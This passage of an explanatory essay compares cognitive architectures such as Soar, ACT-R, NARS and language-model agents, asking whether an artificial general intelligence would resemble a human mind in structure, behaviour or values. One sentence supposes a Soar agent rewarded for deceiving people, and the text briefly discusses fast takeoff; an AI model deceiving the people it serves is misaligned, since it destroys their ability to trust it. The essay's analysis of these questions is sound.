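# Would Cognitive Architectures for Artificial General Intelligence Resemble Human Minds?

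## What a cognitive architecture is, and three ways it could resemble a mind

A cognitive architecture is the set of fixed parts that make up a mind or an AI system, such as its memories and its mechanisms for learning and deciding, together with the way they interact. Psychologists use the term for theories of the human mind, and computer scientists use it for the software that runs those theories. For about half a century, some researchers in both fields have hoped that a good enough design would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do. Whether such an AGI would be organised like a human mind is a separate question from whether it would share human values, and much of the disagreement about these systems comes from treating a yes to one as a yes to the other.

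### Architecture and content

An architecture's content is everything it holds or learns: knowledge, skills and the numerical settings of its parts. In his memoir of nearly fifty years of research on such designs, *In Search of Insight*, Rosenbloom (2025) summarizes the relation between architecture and content with a formula: system = architecture + variations.

When someone learns to drive at forty, her cognitive architecture stays the same, including her memory, her attention and her ability to improve with practice. She gains new content, such as knowledge of road signs, the feel of the clutch and the habit of checking the mirror. If she had spent those months learning Portuguese instead, the same architecture would have acquired different content.

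An architecture by itself does very little. Rosenbloom, in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*, compares it to Newton's law of gravitation without values for the masses and the distance. The equation still implies that heavier bodies pull harder and distant ones pull less, but nobody could calculate an orbit from it. Similarly, a mind without content shows almost no behaviour to compare with a person's, apart from the early stages of learning and some responses that are too fast to depend much on knowledge.

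The same split applies to the neural networks behind today's AI. The architecture of a large language model, a network that learns to predict the next word of a text, fits into a fairly small set of equations. The model's content is the parameter values that training produces, which may number in the trillions in the largest models. Older architectures, by contrast, have many designed parts and a modest store of knowledge, much of which people wrote by hand.

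Most of those older designs are symbolic or hybrid. A symbolic system works on explicit, readable structures such as rules and logical statements. A hybrid system combines symbolic parts with numerical ones, such as neural networks. ACT-R, one of the best-known architectures in psychology, is a hybrid because it uses equations to select which of its if-then rules to apply.

### From Newell to the language-model agent

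The idea of one architecture for the whole mind grew out of Allen Newell's criticism of experimental psychology. In *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973), Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, responded to the papers of a psychology symposium. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and two dozen either-or questions that drove the experiments, such as nature or nurture and serial or parallel processing. He admired the symposium papers but doubted that thirty more years and another 300 excellent papers would produce a science of the mind. He thought each experiment identified a couple of mechanisms but left out the control structure, the part that determines which operation runs next, so someone could always propose a rival explanation. One of his three remedies was to build a single system that would take the instructions for all these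 small experiments and carry them all out.

Newell followed his own advice. In 1983 he persuaded Rosenbloom to stay in Pittsburgh and work with him and John Laird on an architecture called Soar. Meanwhile, the psychologist John Anderson was turning a theory of human memory into the line of architectures that became ACT-R. Newell's 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition* argued for such theories and proposed Soar as a candidate. According to Rosenbloom, ACT-R's builders put accuracy about people ahead of breadth, while Soar's gave up some accuracy to cover more.

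Mainstream AI had by then turned to narrower problems. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007, last revised February 2026), an online introduction, dates the return of general intelligence as a goal to roughly 2004 to 2007. Around 40 researchers met for a workshop in 2006, annual AGI conferences began in 2008, and a journal followed in 2009. Members of this community never agreed on a design, or even on what "general" meant. Some wanted a system that could solve every problem a computer can solve, while others wanted one that could at least attempt any problem it could represent. The definition that is now common, a system that can do what people can do, was one of several.

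Neural networks with many layers then overtook them, making rapid progress from 2012. After ChatGPT appeared, many people began to use "AGI" and "large language model" interchangeably, which Wang blames partly on the media and large companies.

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 are language-model agents, which are trained large language models joined to memory, tools and a control loop so that they can pursue goals. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranks Google's model third on the testing company's index, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) revised in October, gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. Many of its tasks require an agent, including a set in which graders judge whether a code base's maintainer would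 accept the agent's change.

No classical hand-designed architecture is among the leaders. The index covers only language models, so the absence of Soar and ACT-R doesn't by itself show that they are less capable. But Rosenbloom, who has spent his career on classical architectures, concedes that any single trained system has "a huge power advantage" over any individual classical one, where power means the range of problems a system can handle. On architecture alone, he favors the classical designs. They typically learn continuously during use and can reflect on their own reasoning, abilities that a bare language model lacks or has only in a limited form. Engineers who add memory and a control loop to a language model are adding parts of that kind, so the old question of which parts a mind needs is still relevant.

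### Structure, behaviour and values

An AI system could resemble a person in its structure, behaviour or values. Structural resemblance means that the internal parts and processes that produce its behaviour are similar to a person's. Behavioural resemblance means that its outputs, errors or abilities are similar, whatever produces them. Resemblance in values means that its aims and what it treats as good or bad are similar, including whether it cares what happens to others.

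Flight is the usual example of shared function without shared structure, because aeroplanes and birds fly by entirely different mechanisms. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use this comparison to argue that a machine can match a natural ability without explaining how that ability works in nature. They liken current language models and AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, to the aeroplane. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for the mistake of treating human-level performance as a sign of human-like machinery.

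A system can also have the structure without the behaviour. The learner driver had all the architecture of a driver before her first lesson, but she could not yet drive safely.

Values come apart from both. A psychopath has the general organisation of a human mind and lacks ordinary concern for others. A confidence trickster can put on the behaviour of a caring friend for months without the care. And a chess program has the same aim as the grandmaster across the board, checkmate, although it finds its moves by a search that no person could carry out and sometimes picks ones that no person would. (An aim in chess is a very thin sort of value, but it is enough to show that the combination is possible.)

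One kind of resemblance can still be evidence for another, even though a system can have one without the other. Newell thought that enough behaviour could reveal structure. He likened the problem to working out a computer's machine language from the output of running programs, without seeing the code. Many designs could produce the right result on any one task, but they differ in how long their steps take and how much memory they use, so a large and varied set of tasks might single one out. Da Pelo and colleagues are more cautious. They point out that a great many internal organisations can give the same outputs, and that if engineers train a system to reproduce human choices, we should expect it to match them well whatever is going on inside.

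These positions are closer than they look, since Da Pelo and colleagues also want to compare error patterns and response times, not only scores. Matching right answers are weak evidence of shared structure, because there are usually many ways to reach a right answer. The evidence is much stronger if a system's peculiar mistakes and timing match people's on tasks that nobody trained it to imitate.

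### How much structural likeness, and at what level

Structural resemblance is a matter of degree. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described the two extremes in 1979, in a remark that Da Pelo and colleagues quote. If a model of the mind has to satisfy no restrictions, anything that gives the right outputs will do. The result is "the functionalism of the Turing machine", an abstract computer that can run any program. If the model has to satisfy every possible restriction, the modeller ends up reproducing a whole human being. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener made a similar point in 1945 when they said that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one. Any useful model lies somewhere between purely functional and purely structural.

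Da Pelo and colleagues put a number on the position. They start from one or more theories of human cognition and draw up a list of structural constraints, for instance that the mind has a working-memory buffer. Each constraint *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, and the weights add up to 1. It also has a score *sᵢ*, which is 1 if the system implements the mechanism and 0 if it does not. Then:

- structural score: *S* = Σ *wᵢsᵢ*
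- functional score: *F* = 1 − *S*
- functional-structural ratio: *F* / (*S* + 0.01), where the 0.01 only prevents division by zero

A ratio below 1 indicates high structural likeness. With four equally weighted constraints, a system that meets three has a ratio of 0.25/0.76, or about 0.33, and one that meets only one has a ratio of 0.75/0.26, or about 2.9.

The arithmetic is easy, but researchers first have to choose a theory and decide what counts as implementing a mechanism, and both decisions are difficult. For example, the text that a language model can take in at once counts as a working memory if the term means a temporary store for whatever matters to the task at hand. It doesn't count under a stricter definition, a store that holds a few items and loses them within seconds unless the person rehearses them. So one careful researcher could give the same system a 1 and another a 0.

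Wang sorts AI projects by this choice of description. All of them are inspired by human intelligence, but they imitate it at different levels, listed here from most detailed to most general.

| Level | What the project tries to reproduce | Examples | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | The brain, as faithfully as possible | Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a model based on the brain's cortex | Some biological detail may be impossible or pointless to copy |
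| Behaviour | Conduct just like a person's | The Turing test, ChatGPT | Some psychological and social factors may be impossible or pointless to copy |
| Capability | Solutions to practical problems that only people could solve | IBM's quiz-playing Watson, AlphaGo | Special-purpose solutions lack generality |
| Function | A collection of faculties such as memory and reasoning | Soar | The available techniques work badly together |
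| Principle | A general rule of rational conduct | AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer can run; NARS, a reasoning system | One theory may not explain everything |

A claim of structural resemblance might mean that an architecture resembles the brain, or that it resembles a diagram of the mind's faculties, which is Wang's level of function. Da Pelo and colleagues instead use "functional" to mean only that inputs and outputs match. Soar's designers tried to model the faculties and did not try to copy neurons. Two people may therefore agree on how Soar works but disagree about whether it is human-like, because they mean different kinds of resemblance.

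Wang thinks the best way to reach one of these goals is usually a poor way to reach the others. In *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Waser (2009) disagrees and compares researchers who keep to one level to the blind men who each know only one part of the elephant. In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson argue that an AI must resemble human intelligence in certain fundamental aspects, but not necessarily in all. They write that the real problem is "where the similarity lies".

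None of the five levels concerns values. Waser similarly noticed that researchers had classified AI by what it is, how it behaves and what it can do, but had not asked what they wanted it to do.

### Why the answer matters

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people want or value. If a human-like structure brings human-like values with it, then the choice of architecture is a safety measure. Waser argues roughly this, tracing the danger to the view of intelligence as mere problem-solving and proposing to build in more of what makes humans social, above all the desire to live and work in a community. But if a machine can have a human-like structure without the values, as psychopaths do, designers will have to secure those values some other way.

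Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If a few fixed parts supply most of a mind's generality, a project that found the right arrangement of them might make that transition within days or months and leave every other project behind. If generality comes mostly from content, each project would still have to acquire that content through data and training, and a single clever design would matter much less.

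## What the designers built, and what they took from psychology

When an AI architecture has a part that people also have, the designer may have copied it. Soar has a working memory because psychologists in the 1960s and 1970s described one in people, so Soar is no evidence that every general intelligence would need one. The resemblance is more informative if the designer only wanted something that worked and arrived at a human-like part anyway. The designs below include both cases, sometimes within one component. Designers also left out some human features that got in the way, and those omissions are informative too.

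### Soar

Soar and ACT-R both store skills as production rules, if-then statements that pair a condition with an action. Newell and Herbert Simon used such rules to describe how people solve problems. Their 1972 book gives a thermostat as an example: if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace. Production rules were used in logic before psychology. In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) trace them to the logician Emil Post, who used them in 1943 to study logic as the rewriting of strings of symbols. A set of rules also needs a control structure, and designing one is much of the work of designing an architecture.

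In Soar, working memory holds the agent's perceptions, its goals and the results of its reasoning so far. Three long-term stores hold rules, facts and records of past experience. Suppose a delivery robot that runs on Soar has reached a junction with a parcel for room 12. The cycle that Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, describes would go like this:

1. All the rules whose conditions match working memory fire together. Some of them propose operators, which are possible next steps. Here they propose turning left and turning right.
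2. Other rules compare the proposals. A rule might mark one operator as better than another, or reject it outright.
3. Soar selects a single operator.
4. Rules attached to that operator carry it out, by changing working memory or sending a command to the wheels, and the cycle starts again.

If no rule favours left or right, Soar reaches an impasse. It then creates a substate, a temporary workspace that records what went wrong, and runs the same cycle inside it. The robot can simulate each turn there and find that left leads to room 12 sooner. That result breaks the tie, the substate disappears and the robot turns left. A mechanism called chunking then combines the steps that led to the answer into one new rule, which is to prefer left at this junction when carrying a parcel for room 12. Next time, the robot turns left without deliberating. Soar also reaches an impasse when no rule proposes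 anything, or when it has selected an operator but has no rules for carrying it out. A substate can reach an impasse too, and Soar then creates another substate within it.

Much of this came from psychology. The division of memory follows psychological theories, and Rosenbloom and Newell first developed chunking to explain why people get faster with practice. Researchers who model people with Soar treat one selection as about 50 milliseconds of human thought.

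But Laird's main aim was to build capable agents, and Soar lacks several human limits. Its working memory has no maximum size, which Laird says makes complex agents easier to build but makes Soar less likely to capture how people manage short-term memory. Soar can also use a new rule after learning it once. To model closely how people learn procedures, Laird's group had to modify Soar so that a rule took effect only after the system had learned it several times.

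### ACT-R and its memory

ACT-R's builders put accuracy about people first. Anderson, Bothell and colleagues (2004), in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, describe ACT-R as a set of modules for different kinds of work, such as vision, hand movements, memory for facts and keeping track of the current goal. Each module runs independently and shares only what it puts in its buffer, a slot that holds one chunk. A chunk is a small bundle of knowledge, such as the fact that 3 + 4 = 7. (In Soar, confusingly, a chunk is a learned rule.)

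A person who sees 64 and 36 could add them, subtract them or dial them on a phone. In an ACT-R model, the goal buffer determines which of these the model does. If the goal is to add, a rule that matches the goal and the visible digits starts a memory search for the sum of 4 and 6. The memory module searches its whole store in parallel and puts one chunk, 4 + 6 = 10, in its buffer. A second rule matches that chunk, writes 0 and records a carry in the goal buffer, and the model moves to the tens column. Only one rule can fire at a time, and each firing takes about 50 milliseconds.

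ACT-R's builders modelled these narrow channels on people, who are aware of the object they are attending to and not of everything in view. The evidence for the one-rule limit is mixed. In one experiment, people with practice took 445 milliseconds to say which of three tones they had heard and 279 milliseconds to press a key for one of three positions. Doing both tasks at once took them hardly any longer, at 456 and 283 milliseconds. A single bottleneck would seem to predict more interference, but in the ACT-R model of this experiment the two tasks rarely need the bottleneck at the same moment. Psychologists who ran further versions of the experiment disagreed about whether there was a central bottleneck at all.

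The most influential part of ACT-R is its account of memory. Every chunk has an activation, a number that controls how likely the system is to retrieve it and how quickly. The base-level part of that number depends only on when the system used the chunk before:

*B* = ln(Σ *t*⁻ᵈ)

Each *t* is the time since one past use, *d* is the rate of decay, and the sum runs over all the uses. If the system used a fact 10 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago, and *d* has its usual value of 0.5, the recent use contributes 10^−0.5, or about 0.316, and the older one contributes 100^−0.5, or 0.1. Their sum is 0.416, and its natural logarithm is about −0.88.

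Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, applies this sort of calculation to recall. The probability of retrieving a chunk with activation *A* is 1/(1 + e^(−(*A* − τ)/*s*)), where τ is a threshold and *s* is the amount of random noise. With Brasoveanu's settings of τ = −2 and *s* = 0.4, and no help from context, the system would retrieve this fact about 94% of the time. If an hour passes without another use, the chunk stays in the store, but its activation drops to about −3.4 and the probability of retrieving it drops to about 3%. Retrieval also slows down, from roughly a tenth of a second to 1.4 seconds.

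ACT-R forgets because people forget, and the shape of its forgetting curve comes from human data. In the nineteenth century Hermann Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much less effort it took to relearn them later. The saving was 58% after 20 minutes, 44% after an hour, 34% after a day and 21% after 31 days. Brasoveanu shows that a power function of the kind in ACT-R's formula fits these figures, while an exponential curve, on which memory loses the same fraction every hour, does not. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1999), in *Practice and Retention*, fitted the same sum to five experiments in which people had as many as 240 practice trials, and it accounted for both improvement with practice and forgetting. A decay rate of 0.5 became the default because it suited a wide range of applications, although *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), a tutorial by an outsider, complains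 that the rate changes from source to source without explanation.

Anderson also argued that forgetting like this is sensible. In *ACT* (Anderson, 1996) he describes Lael Schooler's study of *New York Times* headlines. The word "AIDS" had a 1.8% chance of appearing in the headlines on any given day, but a 75% chance if "virus" appeared too. The odds that a word would appear fell along a power curve the longer it had been absent. When Schooler asked people to complete fragments of words, their memory followed the same pattern. On this view, activation tracks the odds that a piece of knowledge will soon be needed, so the pieces most likely to be needed are the easiest to recall.

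If Anderson is right, a machine that lived in the same sort of world might benefit from a similar curve, whoever designed it. But the argument depends on search taking significant effort. In Anderson and Schooler's analysis, a memory system stops searching when the effort of considering one more item outweighs the expected gain. A computer with a fast, exact index needs very little computation to consider one more item, so it has much less reason to let old facts become harder to retrieve.

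ACT-R also reproduces a human limitation: the more facts it links to a concept, the more slowly it retrieves each one. In a 1985 experiment, people spent ten days learning to recognize sentences that each put a person in a place, such as a hippie in a park. Each person and each place appeared in either one or three sentences. ACT-R gives each link a strength of *S* − ln(number of facts), so if *S* = 1.5, going from one fact to three lowers a link's strength from 1.5 to about 0.4. The model's predictions correlated at 0.986 with people's recognition times. Practice made everyone faster, but even after ten days people were slower to recognize sentences about concepts with more facts.

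Laird's comparison shows how far the two architectures differ once they get past the parts they share.

| | ACT-R | Soar |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | A fixed set of buffers | No limit on size |
| One deliberate step | One rule | One operator, which many rules propose, compare and carry out |
| When knowledge runs out | No automatic response | Impasse and substate |
| How new rules form | From two rules that fired in a row; the new rule needs repetition before it wins out | From all the reasoning in a substate; the new rule works next time |
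| Facts and experiences | One store | Separate semantic and episodic stores |

ACT-R is closer than Soar to people in its small working memory and slow learning of rules. But Soar has dedicated mechanisms, which ACT-R lacks, for remembering past episodes and for stopping to think when stuck, as people do. Laird's group built these mechanisms to make agents capable, so they are better evidence than anything in ACT-R that a human-like part can be useful in its own right.

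Both architectures also learn from reward, a number that raises or lowers the system's preference for a rule or operator after things go well or badly. The designers borrowed this way of learning but said little about what should be rewarded. Laird notes that the reward comes either from rules or from computations inside the architecture, and that a new task may need new reward rules. Someone could build a Soar agent that earned reward for helping people or for deceiving them without changing any of the mechanisms described above.

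### OpenCog and NARS

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel designed CogPrime, the architecture behind the OpenCog project, more to reach general intelligence than to model people accurately. It stores its knowledge in one shared graph, the Atomspace, whose nodes and links can represent words, facts, goals or pieces of program. Several different processes read from the graph and write to it. One is an uncertain logic that gives each statement a strength and a confidence, so that a conclusion from two examples counts for less than one from two thousand. Another learns programs by generating many small ones, testing them and varying the best. A third allocates attention using a kind of currency. Items earn it by proving useful and spend it on processing time, and those that run out eventually drop out of memory.

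Goertzel's central hypothesis, which he called cognitive synergy, was that these processes would help one another when they got stuck. Suppose a robot is learning to fetch a ball. There are far too many possible routines for the program learner to search, so the logic uses what the robot already knows about balls to rule most of them out, and the attention system directs effort to the parts of the graph that concern balls and floors. The successful routine then goes back into the graph, where the logic can reason about it. Goertzel has argued that a system with most of the parts may perform much worse than the complete one. If so, poor results from an unfinished OpenCog are only weak evidence against the design.

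CogPrime's division of memory into kinds and its system of motives draw partly on psychology, but its evolution of programs and its attention economy do not rest on findings about how people think. Goertzel expected a finished system to differ significantly from a human. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) describes the current rebuild, which its developers believe can reach and surpass the human level through a mixture of autonomous learning and human teaching. They predicted that architectures they considered simple, including language models and anything centred on them, would fall short of human-level AGI. The strongest systems of late 2026 are centred on language models, so the prediction looks weaker than it did in 2023.

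Wang's NARS has fewer parts and one guiding assumption, that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or enough time. Its logic therefore measures truth by the evidence the system has met so far. If *w* is the amount of evidence about a statement and *w*⁺ is the part that supports it, then:

- frequency = *w*⁺/*w*
- confidence = *w*/(*w* + *k*), where *k* is a constant, usually 1

After seeing one raven, a black one, NARS would give the statement "ravens are black" a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5. After ten ravens, nine of them black, the frequency would be 0.9 and the confidence about 0.91. Confidence never reaches 1, because later evidence can always change the frequency. When two conclusions rest on separate evidence, NARS combines them.

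NARS deals with the shortage of time similarly. It gives each task and belief a priority, picks some at random, favouring those with high priority, then takes one small step of inference and moves on. It can answer a question at any point with the best answer it has found so far. When its memory fills up, it throws out low-priority items.

NARS forgets, as ACT-R does, but its forgetting follows from finite storage, and nobody fitted it to Ebbinghaus's data. Wang had the human situation in mind when he assumed finite storage, so he did not rediscover forgetting entirely independently. Finite storage is still a better reason to expect forgetting in other minds than ACT-R's example is. Soar suggests how much forgetting depends on that constraint. It can delete items from working memory when their activation gets low, but its users rarely turn this on because an agent's own reasoning usually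 removes what it no longer needs.

### The wider field and the Common Model

These four are a small sample. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, estimate that researchers had built around 300 cognitive architectures. They found 195 in 17 surveys, catalogues and other sources, and reviewed 84, of which 49 were still active. They also collected more than 900 practical projects. Symbolic designs were especially popular from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, and most new designs after 2000 were hybrids. Only a few projects explicitly aimed at AGI, including Soar, ACT-R, NARS and CogPrime. Others had much narrower aims, such as understanding music or inspecting surfaces for flaws.

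Kotseruba and Tsotsos required architectures to have perception, attention, action selection, memory and learning to be included in their survey, so finding all five in so many of them doesn't show that intelligent systems need them. They relaxed some of their conditions for the newest projects, and they left out deep learning because it did not yet offer a unified framework, though they expected it to play some role in later architectures. The field is also loosely defined. One earlier survey presented Cyc, a large store of hand-written knowledge, as an AGI architecture, although Cyc is not claimed to have general intelligence.

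The Common Model of Cognition, first called the Standard Model of the Mind, was an attempt to write down what the leading designs agree on. It began with a consensus at a 2013 symposium. Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere, one of ACT-R's main developers, then extended it by comparing Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, Rosenbloom's later architecture, and published the result in 2017. The model has five main parts:

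- perception, which delivers changes in the world to working memory
- working memory, which holds the current situation and goals
- procedural memory, which selects one action at a time according to what is in working memory
- declarative memory, which stores facts and experiences
- a motor part, which acts on the world

Each cycle of selection takes about 50 milliseconds. In the model, planning and language have no modules of their own and result from many such cycles. Learning can change the contents of the memories, but not the model's parts or how those parts are connected.

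Agreement among the three architectures is weaker evidence about minds in general than it seems, because Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom wrote the model for human-like minds. They defined these as systems substantially similar to human cognition in structure and process. A capable architecture that worked in an entirely different way would fall outside the model and could not count against it.

The three architectures also did not develop independently. Anderson took production rules from Newell, Soar's base-level activation came from ACT, the forerunner of ACT-R, and Rosenbloom helped build Soar before he designed Sigma. Bello and Bringsjord, in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*, question whether the standard of evidence behind the claimed convergence is high enough. Hinrichs and Forbus (2017), in *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds*,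 argue that the comparison with the Standard Model of particle physics fails because the cognitive version has no symmetry laws to make it predictive and nobody has settled how finely to divide a mind into elements.

Some of the agreement still counts as evidence. Laird's group was willing to drop human features that got in the way, such as a small working memory, but through decades of revision it kept the rule that Soar selects one operator at a time. Early versions of Soar stored all their long-term knowledge as rules. The group later added separate stores for facts and experiences, which brought Soar closer to the human division between knowing how and knowing that. Researchers have also compared the Common Model of Cognition with brain scans, and others continue to build on it, as *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) does.

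A part's absence from the model is harder to interpret. The *2017 Symposium* on the model explains that a missing part often reflects a lack of consensus about it, and does not mean that researchers agreed it was unimportant. Laird's list of things that Soar and ACT-R may be missing includes a sense of elapsed time, the quick appraisals of a situation that may come before emotion, and bodily states that affect the whole system at once. Much of what people care about seems to depend on the last two.

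### Language-model agents

The people who built the first language-model agents mostly wanted them to finish tasks, so any resemblance to a human mind is less likely to be deliberate. In 2023, Sumers and colleagues noticed that these engineers had invented their own terms for parts that cognitive architectures already had. The researchers proposed a common description, Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents (CoALA).

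The designers start from the idea that a language model behaves rather like a production system. A production rule turns one string of symbols into another. A language model takes a string *X* and extends it to *XY*, with a probability for each possible *Y*, so it amounts to an enormous set of learned probabilistic rules. This avoids two old problems with Soar and its relatives, which needed people to write many rules by hand and to describe the world in logical terms. However, nobody can read the learned rules. A language model alone also keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an agent needs other parts.

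CoALA describes those parts under three headings:

- Memory: a working memory for the current decision, and long-term stores for experiences (episodic), facts (semantic) and skills (procedural). The skills are partly in the model's parameters and partly in the agent's code.
- Actions: external ones, such as running a program or moving a robot, and internal ones, which are retrieving from long-term memory, reasoning, and learning by writing to long-term memory.
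- Decision-making: a loop in which the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out.

An agent might be asked to repair a program that fails a test. The request and the error message go into its working memory. The agent retrieves a note from an earlier session about the same file, and the language model generates two possible repairs and predicts that one would break something else. The agent makes the other repair, runs the test, reads the result and saves a note. Soar's designers would recognize nearly every step apart from the use of a language model.

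The early agents had odd combinations of these parts. Voyager, which played the game Minecraft, saved working code as reusable skills. Generative Agents, a simulated town of characters, stored each character's experiences and periodically drew general conclusions from them, a step that engineers call reflection. Tree of Thoughts could propose, evaluate and select among several lines of reasoning but had no long-term memory. Of the five agents that Sumers and colleagues compared, none combined long-term memory with the full process of deliberation.

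Seth Herd, an alignment researcher with a background in computational neuroscience, made the comparison with the brain more directly in a 2023 essay, *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures*. He wrote that a script can give a language model executive function, the human ability to hold a goal, break it into steps and check progress, by prompting it repeatedly. A searchable store of past text gives it episodic memory, and software tools give it senses and hands. He expected each addition to make the others more useful, which is similar to Goertzel's idea of synergy, but with a language model at the center.

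In 2023 engineers wrote planning and self-checking into the loop around the model. From late 2024 developers increasingly trained models to reason at length before answering, and the models learned to plan, detect mistakes and backtrack within their own text, so planning and self-checking moved from the architecture to its content. Memory has mostly stayed outside the model. Coding agents write notes and task lists to files, summarize their own history when the context window (the text a model can take in at once) fills up, and pass parts of a job to other agents that start with a clean context.

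Engineers have therefore put back episodic memory, planning and reflection, but not most of the fine detail that made ACT-R a theory of people. A context window can hold a whole book, far more than human working memory can. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) points out that CoALA has no formal equivalent of Soar's chunking and no activation formulas. Between rounds of training, agents usually learn by saving text, which is quick and takes little compute, without changing the model's parameters, whereas practising a skill for a month changes a person's brain.

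Forgetting is a good example of the gap. Generative Agents chose which memories to retrieve by scoring how recent, important and relevant each one was, which resembles activation. But the recency score fell exponentially, and an exponential curve doesn't fit Ebbinghaus's data. Sumers and colleagues found that researchers had barely studied how agents should change or delete memories. Three years later, *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) called CoALA the standard reference for agent memory and criticized it for giving facts and experiences no separate rules for updating or decay. A fact about how well a training method works should stay until better evidence replaces it, while the memory that a user corrected the agent about that method yesterday should fade unless it turns into a lasting habit.

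Researchers are also adding language models to older architectures. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses them to turn plain-language descriptions into rules for Soar, which could reduce the work of writing rules by hand.

The psychological labels on an agent's parts are optional. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports on a survey that describes the same kind of agent by analogy with an ordinary computer. The context window is main memory, the databases are the disk, and agents still lack a cache, a small fast store for data in frequent use. An engineer who had never heard of episodic memory could have designed a searchable log of past sessions simply to hold text that no longer fits in the context window. That is fairly good evidence that an agent with a long job needs some store outside its working memory, but much weaker evidence that the store has to work like human memory.

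## Arguments on whether any general intelligence must be organised like a human mind

Engineers have found several human-like parts useful, but a general intelligence might still manage without them. To show that it couldn't, we would need to explain why a part is necessary. Wang and colleagues complained that cognitive scientists mostly describe what people do, whereas AI researchers need to know what every intelligent system should do, and why. They suspected that some features of human thought are historical accidents with no use in a machine.

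People who expect AI to converge on a human-like design cite scarce resources, the environment a mind works in, and the statistics of what it will need to remember. People who expect it to diverge cite the huge number of possible designs and the things software can do that brains can't.

### Scarce resources

A mind with unlimited computing power would hardly need an architecture. Goertzel and Monroe (2017), in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, cite a mathematical result that a very short program could act almost optimally if it had near-infinite computing resources. It would predict the future from the simplest accurate model of the past and take whichever action it expected to bring the most reward. Because the program could consider everything, it would not need attention or benefit from forgetting.

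No real system has those resources. Goertzel and Monroe point out that relativity and quantum theory limit how much information can be processed in a given amount of space, time and energy. Every real mind will therefore do some things better than others, and it needs a way to ignore most of what it could think about. Wang also assumed that resources are scarce when he built NARS, which is why it has priorities and forgets.

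In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths names three human limits. People have well under a million hours to learn, one brain each with fixed computing power, and no way to copy its contents into another brain. The language model GPT-3, by contrast, trained on text that would take more than 5,000 years to read aloud.

Griffiths uses a theory called rational metareasoning to work out how a mind should spend limited computation. The mind chooses the computation *c* that maximizes:

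(expected utility of the best action, as judged by *c*) − cost(*c*)

Suppose a robot chooses how to plan a route by taking the expected value of the result and subtracting a penalty for the computation used. A guess scores 79 (80 minus 1) and a careful search scores 65 (95 minus 30), so the robot guesses. If the penalty for computation falls to a tenth, the search scores 92 and the guess 79.9, so the robot searches. It follows the same principle in both cases, but it behaves like a person in a hurry only in the first.

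Mathematicians have used a great deal of computing to show that any Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. But Griffiths notes that the shortest solutions have so little pattern that storing them takes a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their method fits in a booklet. They memorize a few dozen to a few hundred standard sequences and work through subgoals, such as finishing one side first. Griffiths concludes that people form subgoals because they have limited computation, and that intelligence itself doesn't require subgoals.

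However, whether computing power is scarce depends on the task as well as the machine. A Rubik's Cube has a fixed set of positions, while nobody can list every state that a large software project could reach. Coding agents still write themselves task lists, even though they run on a great deal of computing power. So there is good reason to expect any general intelligence to select, approximate and break up large problems, but much less reason to expect it to do so as much as humans do, or by the same mechanisms.

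### A shared environment

Goertzel and Monroe also argue that if a system with limited resources is generally intelligent in a complex environment, its internal dynamics must show many of the same high-level patterns as the environment. They call this the Mind-World Correspondence Principle. Their main example is hierarchy. Many things around us are made of smaller things, and the brain also works in layers.

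They apply similar reasoning to memory. In their account, human intelligence evolved largely so that people could deal with one another in a place they could all see and move around in. Separate memories for episodes, for facts, for skills, and for sensations and movements are a simple and efficient way to support this. An AI that grew up among people and did human work would then have a reason to divide its memory the same way.

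The hierarchy example is weaker than it seems because artificial neural networks, which are also strongly hierarchical, were partly modelled on the brain. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, attributes their hierarchy partly to how easy vision is to study in monkeys, which gave AI researchers a good account of the visual cortex to borrow from. The principle is also hard to test. Goertzel and Monroe express it in category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them, but they don't say how much correspondence is enough, so it is unclear what finding would count against it.

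A mind can also adapt to its world through what it learns, without changing its fixed parts. Cannell (2015), in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, observes that the same kind of general learner becomes a visual system if it trains on images and a speech recognizer if it trains on speech. If so, training on human tasks is a good reason to expect human-like knowledge and skills, but only a weak reason to expect human-like memory systems and control mechanisms.

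### What human forgetting is good for

Anderson's rational analysis explains a mental ability by working out what problem it solves, finding the ideal solution and checking how close people come to it. In *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, Anderson and Schooler (1991) applied this method to forgetting. They defined the need probability *p* of a memory as the chance that a person will need it now. If *C* is the cost of considering a memory and *G* is the value of retrieving it, their rule is to stop searching when *C* > *pG*.

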